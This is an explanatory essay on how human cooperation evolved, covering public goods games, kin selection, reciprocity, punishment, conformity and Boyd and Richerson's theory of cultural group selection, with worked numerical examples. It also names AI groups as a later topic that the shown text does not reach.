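# Culture, inequity aversion and the evolution of human cooperation, with lessons for groups of AI systems

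## Why cooperation in large groups needs an explanation

In evolutionary research, cooperation means benefiting others or the group at some sacrifice to oneself. Many animals cooperate: worker ants give up reproduction to serve the colony, and some birds help at a sister's nest. Humans are unusual in cooperating with so many others with whom they have so little in common. They build irrigation works, pay into common funds and go to war alongside hundreds or thousands of people who are not their relatives. Biologists have found this hard to explain since Darwin, because a person who takes the benefits without contributing ought to do better than one who contributes.

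Two bodies of work on this problem matter most here. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson have argued for decades that people cooperate in large groups because of what they learn from one another, and because groups that have learned different things compete. The primatologist Sarah Brosnan, with colleagues including the behavioural ecologist Redouan Bshary, has studied a narrower topic, the tendency to object when a partner gets more for the same effort.

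Large-scale cooperation is probably older than states and farming. In *Large-scale cooperation in small-scale foraging societies*, Boyd and Richerson gathered cases of mobile hunter-gatherers working together in numbers that no other primate approaches. In 1771 the explorer Samuel Hearne saw between 350 and 600 people using a caribou driveline, a long double row of markers that funnels a herd, near the Coppermine River in northern Canada. At the Olsen-Chubbuck site in Colorado, hunters drove about 200 bison into a ravine 8,500 years ago. Archaeologists estimate from the weight of meat that the party numbered about 150, a less certain figure than Hearne's count. Boyd and Richerson also acknowledge that they looked for large hunts rather than sampling the record at random. Their cases therefore show that foragers could organise on this scale, but it is less certain how often they did.

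### The public goods game

Economists reproduce the problem in the laboratory with a public goods game. Each of four players gets 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally among all four, regardless of what each put in. If everyone gives everything, the pot of 80 becomes 128 and each player ends with 32. If one player keeps his tokens while the other three give all of theirs, the pot of 60 becomes 96 and each player receives 24. The three contributors end with 24, while the fourth ends with 44 because he kept his 20. He is a free rider, someone who benefits from cooperation without contributing to it.

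| Players who give all 20 tokens | Each contributor ends with | Each free rider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

A player gains 12 tokens by keeping his own, whatever the others do. But if all four players keep their tokens, they end up with 20 each when they could have had 32.

*Hunter–Gatherer population structure and the evolution of contingent cooperation* (Boyd, Schonmann and Vicente, 2014) describes the general case, in which a cooperative act costs the actor *c* and produces a total benefit *b*. The *n* members of the group share the benefit, so each receives *b/n*. There is a dilemma whenever *b* is larger than *c* but *b/n* is smaller than *c*. In the four-player game, a token costs 1, produces 1.6 and returns 0.4 to the player who gave it. With fifty players and the same multiplier, a token still produces 1.6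 for the group but returns only 0.032 to the giver.

Evolutionary theorists describe the same difficulty in terms of stability. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everybody follows it, any rare alternative does worse. Suppose that tokens stand for surviving offspring. Unconditional giving is then unstable, because a lone free rider gets 44 tokens while the contributors around him each get 24, so free riders multiply. Universal withholding is stable, because a lone contributor gets 8 while the free riders each get 28. Bshary and Bergmüller, in *Distinguishing four fundamental approaches to the evolution of helping*, point out that stability works in much the same way whether strategies are inherited or learned. An explanation of cooperation therefore has to show both how cooperation keeps free riders from spreading once it is common and how it became common in a population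 that began without it.

### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton gave the standard explanation of sacrifice among animals, known as kin selection. A gene can spread by causing its bearer to help relatives, since relatives are likely to carry copies of it. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours an act of help when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* the benefit to the recipient and *r* their relatedness. Relatedness is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for cousins. The John Templeton Foundation's *The evolution of cooperation*, a review of the field, gives the example of an animal that forgoes two offspring so that a sibling can have ten more. The trait spreads because *rb* is half of ten, or five, which exceeds the cost of two.

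The same calculation applies to the public goods game. A contributed token costs the giver 1 and returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.4 to each of three others, whose gains Hamilton's rule discounts by relatedness. The sum exceeds 1 only if *r* is above 0.5, so four full siblings would exactly break even. With fifty players the threshold rises to about 0.62, far above the relatedness of any group of fifty people. Boyd and his co-authors considered relatedness of up to 0.1 in their model of forager populations. At 0.1, a group of fifty would need a public good worth roughly eight and a half times its cost for kinship alone to make contributing worthwhile.

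Kin selection can support large cooperative groups only where individuals have many close relatives. A termite or ant queen can produce an enormous family of workers, which is why insect colonies grow so large. Most mammals and birds have few close kin, and Boyd and Richerson think this is why their cooperative groups stay small. Chudek, Zhao and Henrich, in *Culture-Gene Coevolution, Large-Scale Cooperation and the Shaping of Human Social Psychology*, raise a further problem for the view that early humans lived as one big family. Hamilton's simple rule assumes that the helper's relatives compete with the population at large. If they compete mainly with each other, helping one cousin harms another, and selection favours help only toward those who are more closely related than the local average. On this argument, living among kin would not produce general goodwill toward the group.

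### Helping those who help back

Unrelated individuals can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly. Under direct reciprocity, each helps the other on condition that the help is returned, so a cheat gains once and then loses a partner. The best-known such strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first encounter and then copies whatever the partner did last. In simple models, cooperation between two players using it can last when the benefit of help, multiplied by the chance of meeting again, exceeds what the helper gives up.

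This works in a pair because withholding help hurts only the one who cheated. In a public goods game, a player cannot withhold from just one other player. In the group of four, the free rider gained 12 tokens by not contributing. If a second player retaliates in the next round by keeping her own 20, the free rider's share falls by 8, but so do the shares of the two players who did nothing wrong. If two players retaliate, the free rider loses 16, more than he gained by not contributing, but the one remaining contributor also loses 16.

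With fifty players, the sanction is nearly useless. The free rider now gains 19.36 tokens, and a player who retaliates by withdrawing her contribution takes only 0.64 of a token from him and the same amount from each of 48 bystanders. Thirty-one people would have to stop contributing to cancel his gain, and by then there would be little cooperation left to protect. Retaliating also makes her 19.36 tokens better off, so she looks like a second free rider to everyone else, and they have the same reason to retaliate against her.

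Reciprocators can be strict or tolerant, but both strategies have problems in large groups. A strict reciprocator contributes only if everyone else did so in the previous round, so cooperation collapses after a single accidental failure to contribute. If each person accidentally fails to contribute one time in fifty, a group of four gets through a round without an accident 92 per cent of the time, but a group of fifty does so only 36 per cent of the time. A tolerant reciprocator keeps contributing as long as some fraction of the group does, which allows free riders to benefit from the contributions of others.

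Boyd and colleagues worked out how tolerant and strict cooperators fare when they start out rare. Tolerant cooperators continued if at least about a quarter of the group had cooperated in the previous round. In groups of ten, they could spread after a modest number of rounds if the public good was valuable enough and relatedness was not too low. In groups of forty with low relatedness, they needed a very large number of rounds. When the benefits were only twice what cooperators gave up, no number of rounds was enough. Even when tolerant cooperators spread, they remained a minority among free riders, and strict cooperators were very unlikely to start spreading at all. These results are close to the best that reciprocity can do, because the model made the generous assumption that successful groups could grow without crowding out their own members.

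*Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation* (Richerson, Boyd and Henrich, 2002) reports that in repeated laboratory games over a common resource, early defections provoke further ones until contributions approach zero. Players start out willing to contribute, but their only way to respond to a free rider is to withhold their own contributions.

Many researchers nevertheless think kinship and reciprocity are the whole explanation. According to the mismatch hypothesis, human social psychology evolved in bands of 20 or 30 people, where these mechanisms were enough, and it now mistakenly leads people to cooperate with strangers in cities. The communal hunts are evidence against this, if they were as common as Boyd and Richerson believe. Chudek and colleagues add that reciprocity should have made people good at noticing when a relationship is about to end. Foragers also grew old and fell ill, and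 anyone with a dying partner had reason to stop helping him. People who helped everyone as if they would meet again would have been at a serious disadvantage even in a small band.

### Reputation and punishment

Two other mechanisms can penalise a free rider without harming the rest of the group. One is indirect reciprocity, in which people help someone because a good reputation brings help from third parties. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, showed that selection on individuals can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the two never meet again. A free rider in a group of fifty could then lose his neighbours' help when he falls sick, while they keep contributing to the common pot. But the neighbours have to know what he did, and reliable knowledge of this kind is harder to maintain as groups grow. Richerson and colleagues regard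 some version of indirect reciprocity as perhaps the most plausible rival to their own account, but they object that most versions do not explain why humans use it so heavily and other animals do not.

The other mechanism is to punish free riders directly, but someone has to be willing to do it. Suppose a player can spend 3 tokens on a reprimand that makes a free rider contribute his 20 in the next round. In the group of four, her own share rises by 8 tokens, so she gains 5 overall. In the group of fifty, it rises by only 0.64, so she loses more than two tokens while the benefit goes mostly to others. Boyd and Richerson give the example of a battle involving 300 fighters. One man hanging back hardly alters the chance of victory, but whoever confronts him bears the full burden of the confrontation. They cite an estimate that self-interested punishment in warfare stops working at about three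 dozen fighters, though it may work in larger groups where contributing requires little sacrifice.

The result is a second dilemma. Henrich and Boyd (2001) describe punishers as providing a public good, which others can exploit. A second-order free rider cooperates but leaves the punishing of free riders to others. He contributes to the pot, so nobody can fairly call him a cheat, and he ends each round slightly ahead of the punishers, who give up some of their payoff to punish. Theorists have built several models in which punishment survives despite second-order free riding.

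Punishment can also enforce rules unrelated to the public good, such as what clothes to wear, just as well as it can enforce a rule against hanging back in battle. Once enough people enforce a rule, each individual does better by following it, whether it helps the group, harms it or has no effect. So punishment might explain why cooperative rules persist, but not why they are common among the many rules that could persist.

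The ultimatum game is the simplest demonstration that people will give up tokens to punish others. One player proposes how to divide a sum, say 20 tokens, and the other accepts or refuses. If she accepts, both receive what he proposed. If she refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about her own tokens would accept an offer of 4, but many people refuse such offers, giving up 4 tokens to deprive a stranger of 16. The responder may be enforcing a norm, a shared rule of behaviour whose breach draws disapproval or punishment, which she learned from the people around her. Or she may simply dislike getting less than a partner, a motive that economists have expressed in a formula and that Brosnan and others have looked for in animals. The game alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

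### Culture as a second system of inheritance

Some facts about human cooperation are also hard to explain by genes alone. Chudek and colleagues observe that communities in the same environment cooperate on different things. Some join forces for war and fishing, while others just downstream do so for house-building and ritual. Some societies have hardly any collective action beyond the extended family. And over the last 12,000 years, certain populations went from small communities to cities and states, which is little time for genetic evolution. These differences are local and recent, as learned differences tend to be.

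*Trust and Cooperation* quotes Richerson and Boyd's definition of culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning. It includes skills, such as how to build a kayak, and beliefs about who deserves help and how to treat someone who holds back from a group effort. Boyd and Richerson treat culture as a system of inheritance alongside genes, because people differ in what they have learned, they pass it on, and some skills and beliefs become more common while others become rarer. Researchers can therefore track how common a custom is over time with much the same mathematics that geneticists use for genes.

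Genes and culture are copied in different ways. A person gets her genes once, from two parents, but she can learn from an aunt, a rival or a friend her own age, and she can change her mind at forty. She can also choose whom to copy, which has no counterpart in genetic inheritance. Richerson and colleagues give special weight to two rules of thumb, copying the successful and copying the majority. New variants also arise differently, since mutations occur without regard to what would be useful, whereas people who alter a tool or a rule usually have some improvement in mind. All this makes cultural change fast, but an idea that passes easily between peers can spread even when it harms those who hold it.

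The most important difference between genes and culture for cooperation is how migration affects them. Migrants bring their genes into a new group, which over generations reduces the genetic differences between neighbouring groups, but cultural differences remain if migrants adopt the local customs. Groups can therefore exchange members and still keep distinct norms, which allows competition between groups to favour some norms over others.

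The rest of the evidence has to settle three questions: whether such competition is what spread cooperative norms among humans, what part a dislike of inequity plays in keeping people or animals cooperating, and whether either mechanism could work among AI agents.

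## The cultural account of Boyd and Richerson

Boyd and Richerson summarise their argument in *Culture and the evolution of human cooperation* (2009). It has four steps. First, people evolved the ability to learn from one another, which let customs adapt much faster than genes. Second, because more than one custom can be stable, neighbouring groups settled on different customs and stayed different. Third, the groups competed, and cooperative norms spread because the groups that held them did better. Fourth, life under those norms favoured genes that made people prone to shame and guilt and docile enough to accept local rules.

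The third step is cultural group selection, in which cultural traits spread because the groups that hold them outcompete or outlast other groups, or are copied by them. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2014), in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*, present it as an update of Darwin's idea that a tribe whose members were loyal, brave and ready to help one another would defeat other tribes. This requires tribes to differ in these qualities for long enough that winning and losing can change how common the qualities are. Most of the theory is about how such differences between groups could arise and last.

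### Fast learning and stable differences

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2010), in *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation*, point out that new norms and practices often spread through a whole community in less than a generation. Groups that adapt this quickly diverge when the best behaviour for each person depends on what everybody else is already doing. If one behaviour were best everywhere, they would all converge on it.

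Punishment produces this situation easily. In the four-player public goods game, a player ends up 12 tokens better off by keeping his 20 tokens than by contributing them. Suppose that in one village every contributor fines each free rider 10 tokens, ignoring for now what fining costs the contributors. A lone free rider pays 30 tokens in fines and ends with 14, while the three contributors end with 24 each. In a second village nobody fines anyone, and a lone contributor ends with 8 tokens while his neighbours have 28 each. A player therefore does better to contribute in the first village and to keep his tokens in the second.

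Payoff-biased imitation, or copying those who are doing better than oneself, therefore favours contributing in the first village and free riding in the second. A free rider who moves to the first village finds that his new neighbours are better off than he is, and he starts to contribute. A contributor who moves to the second village stops contributing for the same reason. The villages may differ only because of some accident in their past, and neither has to be wiser than the other.

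### How different groups have to be

Many cooperative acts still leave the person who does them worse off than his neighbours. A tendency to act this way becomes less common within every group, and can spread overall only if groups that have more of it gain enough to make up for the loss. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, used the Price equation to calculate how large this gain must be. The equation separates the total change in a trait into change between groups and change within them.

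Let *p* be the fraction of a group that has the trait. Let *G* be how much the group's average payoff rises as *p* goes from 0 to 1, and let *L* be how much less a member with the trait earns than a member of the same group without it. People with higher payoffs leave more copies of their behaviour, through children or imitators. The trait's gain between groups is then proportional to *G* times the variance of *p* across groups. Its loss within groups is proportional to *L* times the average across groups of *p*(1 − *p*), which is the variance of the trait within a single group.

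These two variances add up to the total variance in the population. Geneticists write F_ST, or simply *F*, for the fraction of the total that lies between groups. It is 0 when all groups have the same mix and 1 when each group is uniform and the groups differ. The trait spreads when *G* × *F* is greater than *L* × (1 − *F*), or

*G*/*L* > (1 − *F*)/*F*.

For cooperation to spread, the gain between groups divided by the loss within them has to exceed the ratio of variation within groups to variation between them.

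Two groups of 100 people playing the public goods game show how demanding this is. A group in which everyone contributes averages 32 tokens and a group in which nobody does averages 20, so *G* is 12. A free rider gets the same share of the pot as a contributor and also keeps his own tokens, so *L* is 20 and *G*/*L* is 0.6. In both cases below, half of the 200 people contribute at the start.

| | Contributors are 90% and 10% of the two groups | Contributors are 55% and 45% of the two groups |
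|---|---|---|
| Variance between groups | 0.16 | 0.0025 |
| Average variance within groups | 0.09 | 0.2475 |
| *F* | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| *G*/*L* must exceed | 0.56 | 99 |
| Contributors overall after one generation | 50.5% | 31% |

When the groups are very different, the contributors' share falls in both, from 90 to 84 per cent in one and from 10 to 1.5 per cent in the other. Their overall share still rises slightly, because the group with more contributors leaves 3,080 copies and the other leaves 2,120. When the groups are nearly alike, the benefits of contributing go to free riders almost as often as to contributors. The experimenter would have to multiply the pot by more than 100, instead of 1.6, for contributing to spread.

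Even in the favourable case the success is brief, because free riders keep multiplying inside the better group. By the third generation, contributors have fallen to 47 per cent of the whole population. Group competition can therefore favour a costly trait in the long run only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

The condition also does not apply to all norms. Boyd and Richerson (2010), in *Transmission coupling mechanisms*, distinguish costly traits of this kind from norms that are stable once they are common. In the village with fines, contributors do better than free riders, so competition between groups does not have to outweigh a loss within the group. Whether the norm lasts there depends on whether people adapt to it faster than migration brings in people with other norms.

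### Migration and conformity

Foragers often move between groups. John Hawks, in *How much was migration a creative force for culture change?*, cites Joe Birdsell's estimate that 14 per cent of marriages among Australian hunter-gatherers were between members of different tribes. If one spouse moves in each of these marriages, about 7 per cent of the married adults in a tribe came from another tribe.

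If people copy one another at random, that is enough to erase a difference between two neighbours fairly quickly. Suppose two tribes are the same size, 90 per cent of people contribute in one and 10 per cent in the other, and payoffs have no effect. If 7 per cent of each tribe are incomers from the other in every generation, the figures after ten generations are 59 and 41 per cent. *F* has fallen from 0.64 to 0.03, so to spread, a costly trait would now need a gain between groups about 31 times its loss within them.

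Conformist transmission can preserve the difference between the two tribes despite migration. A conformist copies the most common behaviour more often than its frequency alone would predict, so if three of the four people she observes do one thing, her chance of doing it too is above three-quarters. Suppose that everyone in the two tribes looks at three people and does what most of them do. The first exchange of migrants lowers the share of contributors in the first tribe from 90 to 84 per cent, but copying then raises it to 93 per cent. The tribes eventually settle at about 98 and 2 per cent contributors, even though migration continues at the same rate.

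Conformity of this kind can also keep a costly behaviour common if the tendency to copy the majority is strong enough to outweigh the better payoff of the few who avoid the behaviour. It works just as well to maintain free riding when most people are free riders.

Henrich and Boyd, in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences*, found that a tendency to copy the common behaviour can evolve because it benefits the individual. When the environment varies from place to place, the behaviour that suits a place tends to be the most common one there, so a newcomer who copies the majority usually learns something that works. On this view, people conform because it helps them find food and avoid poison, and lasting differences between groups are a by-product.

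Richerson, Baldini and their co-authors list several other factors that help keep groups culturally different. People use dialect and similar markers to decide whose behaviour to copy, which makes them less likely to imitate migrants. A complicated institution is hard to borrow because even its own members may not fully understand how it works. And if most people learn from a few prestigious individuals, chance differences between those individuals become differences between whole groups.

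### Conquest, copying and migration

Groups with different norms can compete in three ways. In the first, one group replaces another. A group whose norms help it win wars, feed itself or avoid internal feuds will grow and split into daughter groups, while others shrink or break up. Richerson and his co-authors describe this process as relatively slow.

Cultural selection among groups can occur without the losers dying. Bell and colleagues consider cases where victors routinely absorb the members of failed groups. Like other migrants, the newcomers mix their genes into the group, but they or their children adopt the victors' customs. Such conquest therefore causes little group-level selection on genes, though it can cause strong selection on norms.

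Boyd, Richerson and Henrich simulated replacement with 50 groups of 1,000 people each. At the start, everyone in one group had a trait that protects a group from collapse, and nobody in the other 49 had it. A group with no members who had the trait had a 1.5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, which they chose to roughly match extinction rates in tribal societies. When a group collapsed, settlers from a single surviving group took over its territory. The trait spread over 500 simulated years while *F* remained at about 0.8. The results were similar when groups with the trait were more likely to win conflicts or to colonise empty land.

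The second route is copying. People who see that a neighbouring group is better off may adopt its norms, and nobody has to die or move. But someone who adopts a foreign norm alone does badly among people who follow the local one and soon drops it, so enough people have to switch at about the same time to make the new norm the better choice.

Whether the better norm spreads depends on which groups people meet. If there are 50 groups and people are equally likely to meet members of any other group, only about one outsider in 49 comes from the group with the better norm. In the simulation with strong imitation and this pattern of contact, the norm stayed common where it started but did not spread. If each group has just two neighbours, half of the outsiders that a neighbouring group meets come from the successful group. That neighbour can then adopt the new norm, followed by its own neighbour,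 and so on across the population.

The third route is migration towards successful groups. People leave badly run groups for better-run ones, and the groups they leave grow weaker, which may persuade their leaders to adopt foreign norms. This route works only if migrants adopt the customs of the group they join. If they keep their old customs, the successful group gradually becomes more like the groups they left.

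All three routes reduce the differences between groups that they depend on. Groups become more alike whenever one conquers another, copies another's norms or converts a migrant. Cultural group selection therefore continues only while new differences arise about as fast as competition removes them.

### Genes that suit a world of norms

In the last step of the argument, once norms and punishment are part of daily life, they affect which genes selection favours. Someone who often breaks the rules may lose allies, food, a spouse or his life, while someone who feels ashamed at the thought of breaking them avoids these losses. Competition between groups made the norms common, but ordinary selection among individuals within a group can then spread genes that make people prone to this shame. This is gene–culture coevolution, in which what people learn changes the selection on their genes and their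 genes change what they can learn.

Chudek and Henrich, in *Culture–gene coevolution, norm-psychology and the emergence of human prosociality*, begin the process earlier, with knowledge unrelated to cooperation. As people accumulated skills with tools, fire and food, being good at learning from others became an advantage. People who learned from the same neighbours came to behave alike. It then became useful to know what everyone in the community did, such as where the camp moved in a given season or which gesture warned of a snake, because anyone who behaved differently was at a disadvantage.

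Punishment made the consequences of breaking norms worse. According to Chudek and Henrich, people evolved a psychology for recognising norms, remembering them and noticing when others break them. In their account, shame keeps people from breaking norms, guilt prompts them to make amends when they do, and pride goes with adopting a norm as their own and championing it. Boyd and Richerson use "docility" to mean a readiness to go along with the rules of whatever group one lives in.

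Genes of this kind would make people good at learning local rules and uncomfortable about breaking them, but would not determine what people cooperate on. This fits the observation that neighbouring communities cooperate on quite different things. The genes would also have evolved in small societies. Richerson and his co-authors think that the relevant groups were tribes united by a common language, and that states and firms are too recent to have had much effect on human genes.

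This account uses "success" in two senses. A norm can spread because people imitate its followers, even if those followers have no more children than anyone else, but a gene for shame can spread only if its bearers leave more descendants. Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, discusses the criticism that cultural group selection theory fails to separate these two kinds of selection. The criticism matters most for the last step, from norms to genes. A conquest that leaves the losers childless can affect both, while a norm that spreads by imitation affects genes only if people who break it then raise fewer children.

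### Can culture make cooperation harder?

The biologists Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, with several colleagues, challenged the account on mathematical grounds. Two papers they published in 2008 compared altruism that people inherit from their parents, much as they inherit genes, with altruism that people copy from one another. Altruism evolved under a narrower range of conditions when people copied it. When altruism is inherited, emigrants leave a successful group, which reduces competition among the descendants who remain. When people copy, ideas spread to other groups without anyone leaving, so competition within the group isn't reduced in this way.

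Lehmann and Feldman also argued that conformity works against altruism. A new altruistic behaviour is rare, so people who copy the majority will not copy it. In their model, conformist learning made it harder for rare altruists to increase.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich replied that they had claimed only that fast cultural adaptation helps cooperation where several norms can be stable, not that every form of culture does. They attributed the contrary results to different assumptions. In the comparison of copying with inheritance, learning was so weak relative to the flow of ideas between groups that it had no effect on how much groups differed. In the model of conformity, people from all groups mixed completely in every generation, so if an altruistic group formed by chance, its offspring scattered at once and conformity worked against them in their new groups.

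They tested the first assumption with a simulation of 500 groups of 100 people, half of which began with one norm and half with another. People learned from someone outside their group 2 per cent of the time. The between-group share of variation, *F*, fell to about 0.2 when people had only a weak tendency to copy the better-off, but stayed at about 0.8 when the tendency was strong. For a trait that puts individuals at a disadvantage within their group to spread, the gain between groups would have to be four times the loss within them at an *F* of 0.2, but only a quarter of the loss at 0.8.

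The gap widens as groups grow. With weak learning, groups differ because their members happen to copy the same few people, which is less likely in a larger group. For groups of 1,000, the approximation that Lehmann and his colleagues used gives an *F* of about 0.025, which makes the required ratio 39. With strong learning, group size hardly matters, because members resemble one another by adapting to the same local norm.

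Lehmann and Feldman had suggested that large groups could also differ if most people in each group copied a single prominent teacher. If each person copies the teacher with probability *t*, the between-group share in a very large group approaches *t*². A share of 0.8 would require almost nine people in ten to copy the same individual. Henrich and James Broesch asked people in a Fijian village of 210 whom they would go to for advice about fishing, yams and medicinal plants. Some villagers were much more popular than others, but the chance that two people would learn from the same adviser was only about 3 to 5 per cent. Boyd and his co-authors find it still less plausible that four million Kamba in East Africa share a language and many beliefs because they copied a handful of people.

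The reply successfully defends the theory's logic. It explains why the two sides reached opposite results, and it turns the disagreement into a question about how fast people adopt local norms compared with how often they mix. The evidence from Fiji counts against the teacher model, but it does not show that people adopt cooperative norms quickly enough. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich accept that their critics' models may suit smaller units, such as bands or villages within a single people.

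Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, repeat the finding that conformity can undermine helping, and they cite models in which non-conformists outcompete conformists. They also doubt that people blindly copy others when they would do better not to. This is a serious problem for any version of the account in which conformity alone sustains a sacrifice. It has much less force where norm-breakers are punished, because following the local norm is then in each person's interest.

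### Where the first cooperators came from

Neal objects that the account presupposes cooperation and therefore explains how cooperation expanded rather than how it began. The simulations give this objection some support, since in the run with 50 groups, every member of one group already had the beneficial trait before competition started. Chudek and Henrich say that cooperative strategies of the kind they review cannot spread while they are rare, and that something else has to get them started.

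Culture itself may also require some cooperation. A selfish person would rather be told truthfully where to find food than tell others, and Chudek and Henrich count honest teaching as a cooperative dilemma. Norms also need peaceful contact between groups to spread by copying. Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) report in *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates* that many of the contacts they recorded between forager bands were cooperative. This supports the idea that norms spread by copying, but it also means that the bands among whom they spread this way were already on good terms.

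Boyd and Richerson concede part of Neal's point. In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, they start from ancestors who lived in small groups and cooperated to a limited extent, based on kinship and reciprocity, and ask how larger societies grew out of these groups. They never claimed that culture produced the first act of help between two apes. If "origin" means that first act, Neal is right, and Hamilton's rule and direct reciprocity have to explain it.

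"Origin" can also mean the first appearance of a large-scale cooperative norm in a particular group. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich propose three ways this could happen without any earlier norm of the kind. One is chance, since in a small group a few accidents of who copies whom can make a rare behaviour common. Another is that people pick up a cooperative habit along with something else they want to copy. They imagine a lakeside village where low-status fishermen, who work as a small cooperative, become the main providers of food after the weather changes. Others imitate their fishing and become more cooperative as well.

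The third possibility is that a whole group draws the same lesson from one event. Boyd and Richerson suggest that defeat in the Second World War turned Japan from militarism towards pacifism, and that Japan might have drawn the opposite lesson if the Battle of Midway had gone differently. Only one group in a large population has to change in one of these ways, because competition can then spread the change.

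These proposals answer the logic of Neal's objection, since a rare accident in one group is a much smaller assumption than cooperation everywhere. But they have little evidence behind them, because the village is imaginary and the Japanese already had a state and an army. The chance route also conflicts with another part of the theory, because the strong learning that preserves differences between groups also tends to wipe out a rare behaviour before chance can make it common. Boyd and his co-authors acknowledge this and note that the other two routes do not have this weakness.

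The objection is strongest when applied to the emotions. Richerson and his co-authors say that copying successful groups and moving to them depend partly on feelings such as sympathy and patriotism, and they explain those feelings by the coevolution of genes and norms. The circularity is harmless if weak feelings supported modest norms, which then favoured somewhat stronger feelings. The process still needs a starting point, and some researchers think that kinship and reciprocity had already produced a lot of cooperation before group competition mattered. The psychologist Donald Campbell dated the change to as late as the first states, about 5,000 years ago. The communal hunts of foragers are evidence against so late a date, but they don't explain how the members of the first large hunting party came to trust each other to do their part.

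## How punishment can hold cooperation in place

In the village where contributors fined free riders, every player did better by contributing. That example left out what contributors give up to impose fines, and it assumed that the rule they enforced was useful. Boyd and Richerson (1992) addressed both issues in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

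Boyd and Richerson found that punishers can spread at first if they gain more from the extra contributions than they lose by punishing. But they remain a modest share of the group because of second-order free riding, in which others benefit from the punishment without doing any themselves. Punishing becomes stable only if people also punish those who fail to punish, those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on without end, so that nobody gains by leaving the punishing to others.

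A rule enforced this way does not have to be useful. Suppose the four players of the public goods game must each throw their 20 tokens into a river, and each player imposes a 10-token fine on anyone who refuses. A player who keeps his tokens pays 30 in fines and ends up 10 in debt, while the others end with nothing, so he does better to throw his tokens away. If the players also fine anyone who fails to fine, the custom can last indefinitely, although all four would be 20 tokens better off without it.

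Punishment can sustain a custom of putting tokens into a common pot, which leaves each person with 32, or a custom of throwing them into the river, which leaves each person with none. Boyd and Richerson therefore rely on competition between groups to select the useful custom.

### A handicap that shrinks

An endless chain of punishment is implausible, because few people would punish a neighbour for failing to punish someone who had failed to punish a free rider. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) presents a model without this chain. Its punishers contribute and then punish every free rider in the group, but they don't punish other contributors, including those who don't punish. This is altruistic punishment, in which a person accepts a loss to punish a free rider and expects no material return.

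Let *x* be the fraction of the group who contribute without punishing and *y* the fraction who contribute and punish. The rest, 1 − *x* − *y*, are free riders. A member who contributes gives up *c*, and each member would receive *b* if everyone contributed. A free rider would lose *p* if everyone punished him, and a punisher would lose *k* if everyone else were a free rider.

| Type | Payoff |
|---|---|
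| Contributor who does not punish | *b*(*x* + *y*) − *c* |
| Free rider | *b*(*x* + *y*) − *py* |
| Punisher | *b*(*x* + *y*) − *c* − *k*(1 − *x* − *y*) |

All three types get the same benefit from the pot, so who does best depends on the other terms. Free riders lose their advantage when *py* is greater than *c*. With *p* at 0.8 and both *c* and *k* at 0.2, this happens once punishers make up more than a quarter of the group.

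Contributors who do not punish are second-order free riders, and they do better than punishers by *k* times the share of the group that does not contribute. This gap is 0.19 when non-contributors make up 95 per cent of the group, but only 0.02 when they make up 10 per cent. In a group without punishers, a contributor is 0.2 behind a non-contributor whether non-contributors are rare or common. Competition between groups has to outweigh the losses within them, and punishers in a mostly cooperative group lose only a tenth as much as contributors in a group without punishers.

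The handicap never fully disappears, because some people fail to contribute by mistake. In an isolated group, contributors who do not punish would slowly replace punishers, and free riders would return once punishers fell below a quarter of the group. Boyd, Gintis and their co-authors simulated 128 groups over 2,000 periods to test whether competition between groups could prevent this. They started with one group of punishers and 127 groups of free riders, and set migration at 1 per cent per period. Each group had on average a 0.75 per cent chance per period of losing its place to another, and groups with fewer free riders were more likely to win. At that rate, a typical place is taken over 15 times during a run.

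Cooperation remained common in groups of up to about 100. If each unit in the simulation stands for a family that acts together, a group of 100 represents about 600 people, roughly the upper end of Hearne's estimate for the caribou hunt. Without punishers, the same competition sustained cooperation only in much smaller groups.

The result depends partly on migration and on the strength of the penalty, *p*. High migration makes the groups too alike for competition between them to matter. Weaker penalties require more punishers. If *p* were 0.4 instead of 0.8, half the group would have to punish before free riding stopped being advantageous. If *p* were below 0.2, even a group made up almost entirely of punishers could not deter free riding.

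Fixed monitoring costs weaken the argument most. Keeping watch lowers a punisher's payoff even when there is nobody to punish. If it lowered his payoff by 0.1 per period, his handicap would be 0.12 with 10 per cent free riders and could never fall below 0.1. Punishing would then be a steady sacrifice, much like contributing, and in the simulations cooperation failed. How serious this is depends on the activity. The men on either side of a fighter who hangs back can see him without extra effort, but somebody has to walk the length of an irrigation canal to find out who is taking too much water.

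Cooperation also failed in a variant where groups did not replace one another and people only copied successful neighbouring groups. One likely reason is that the best-off members of a cooperative group are the contributors who do not punish, so outsiders copy them. Copying can spread a norm if following it is already each person's best choice, but altruistic punishment does not meet that condition and, in this model, depends on groups replacing one another.

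### Conformity among punishers

Punishment would depend less on competition between groups if something within the group offset the punisher's small disadvantage. In *Why People Punish Defectors*, Henrich and Boyd (2001) proposed that conformist transmission does this. In their model, α measures how strongly people copy the majority relative to copying those who are doing well. It has to be below 0.5, because above that a common behaviour would stay common however harmful it was, and no useful new practice could spread.

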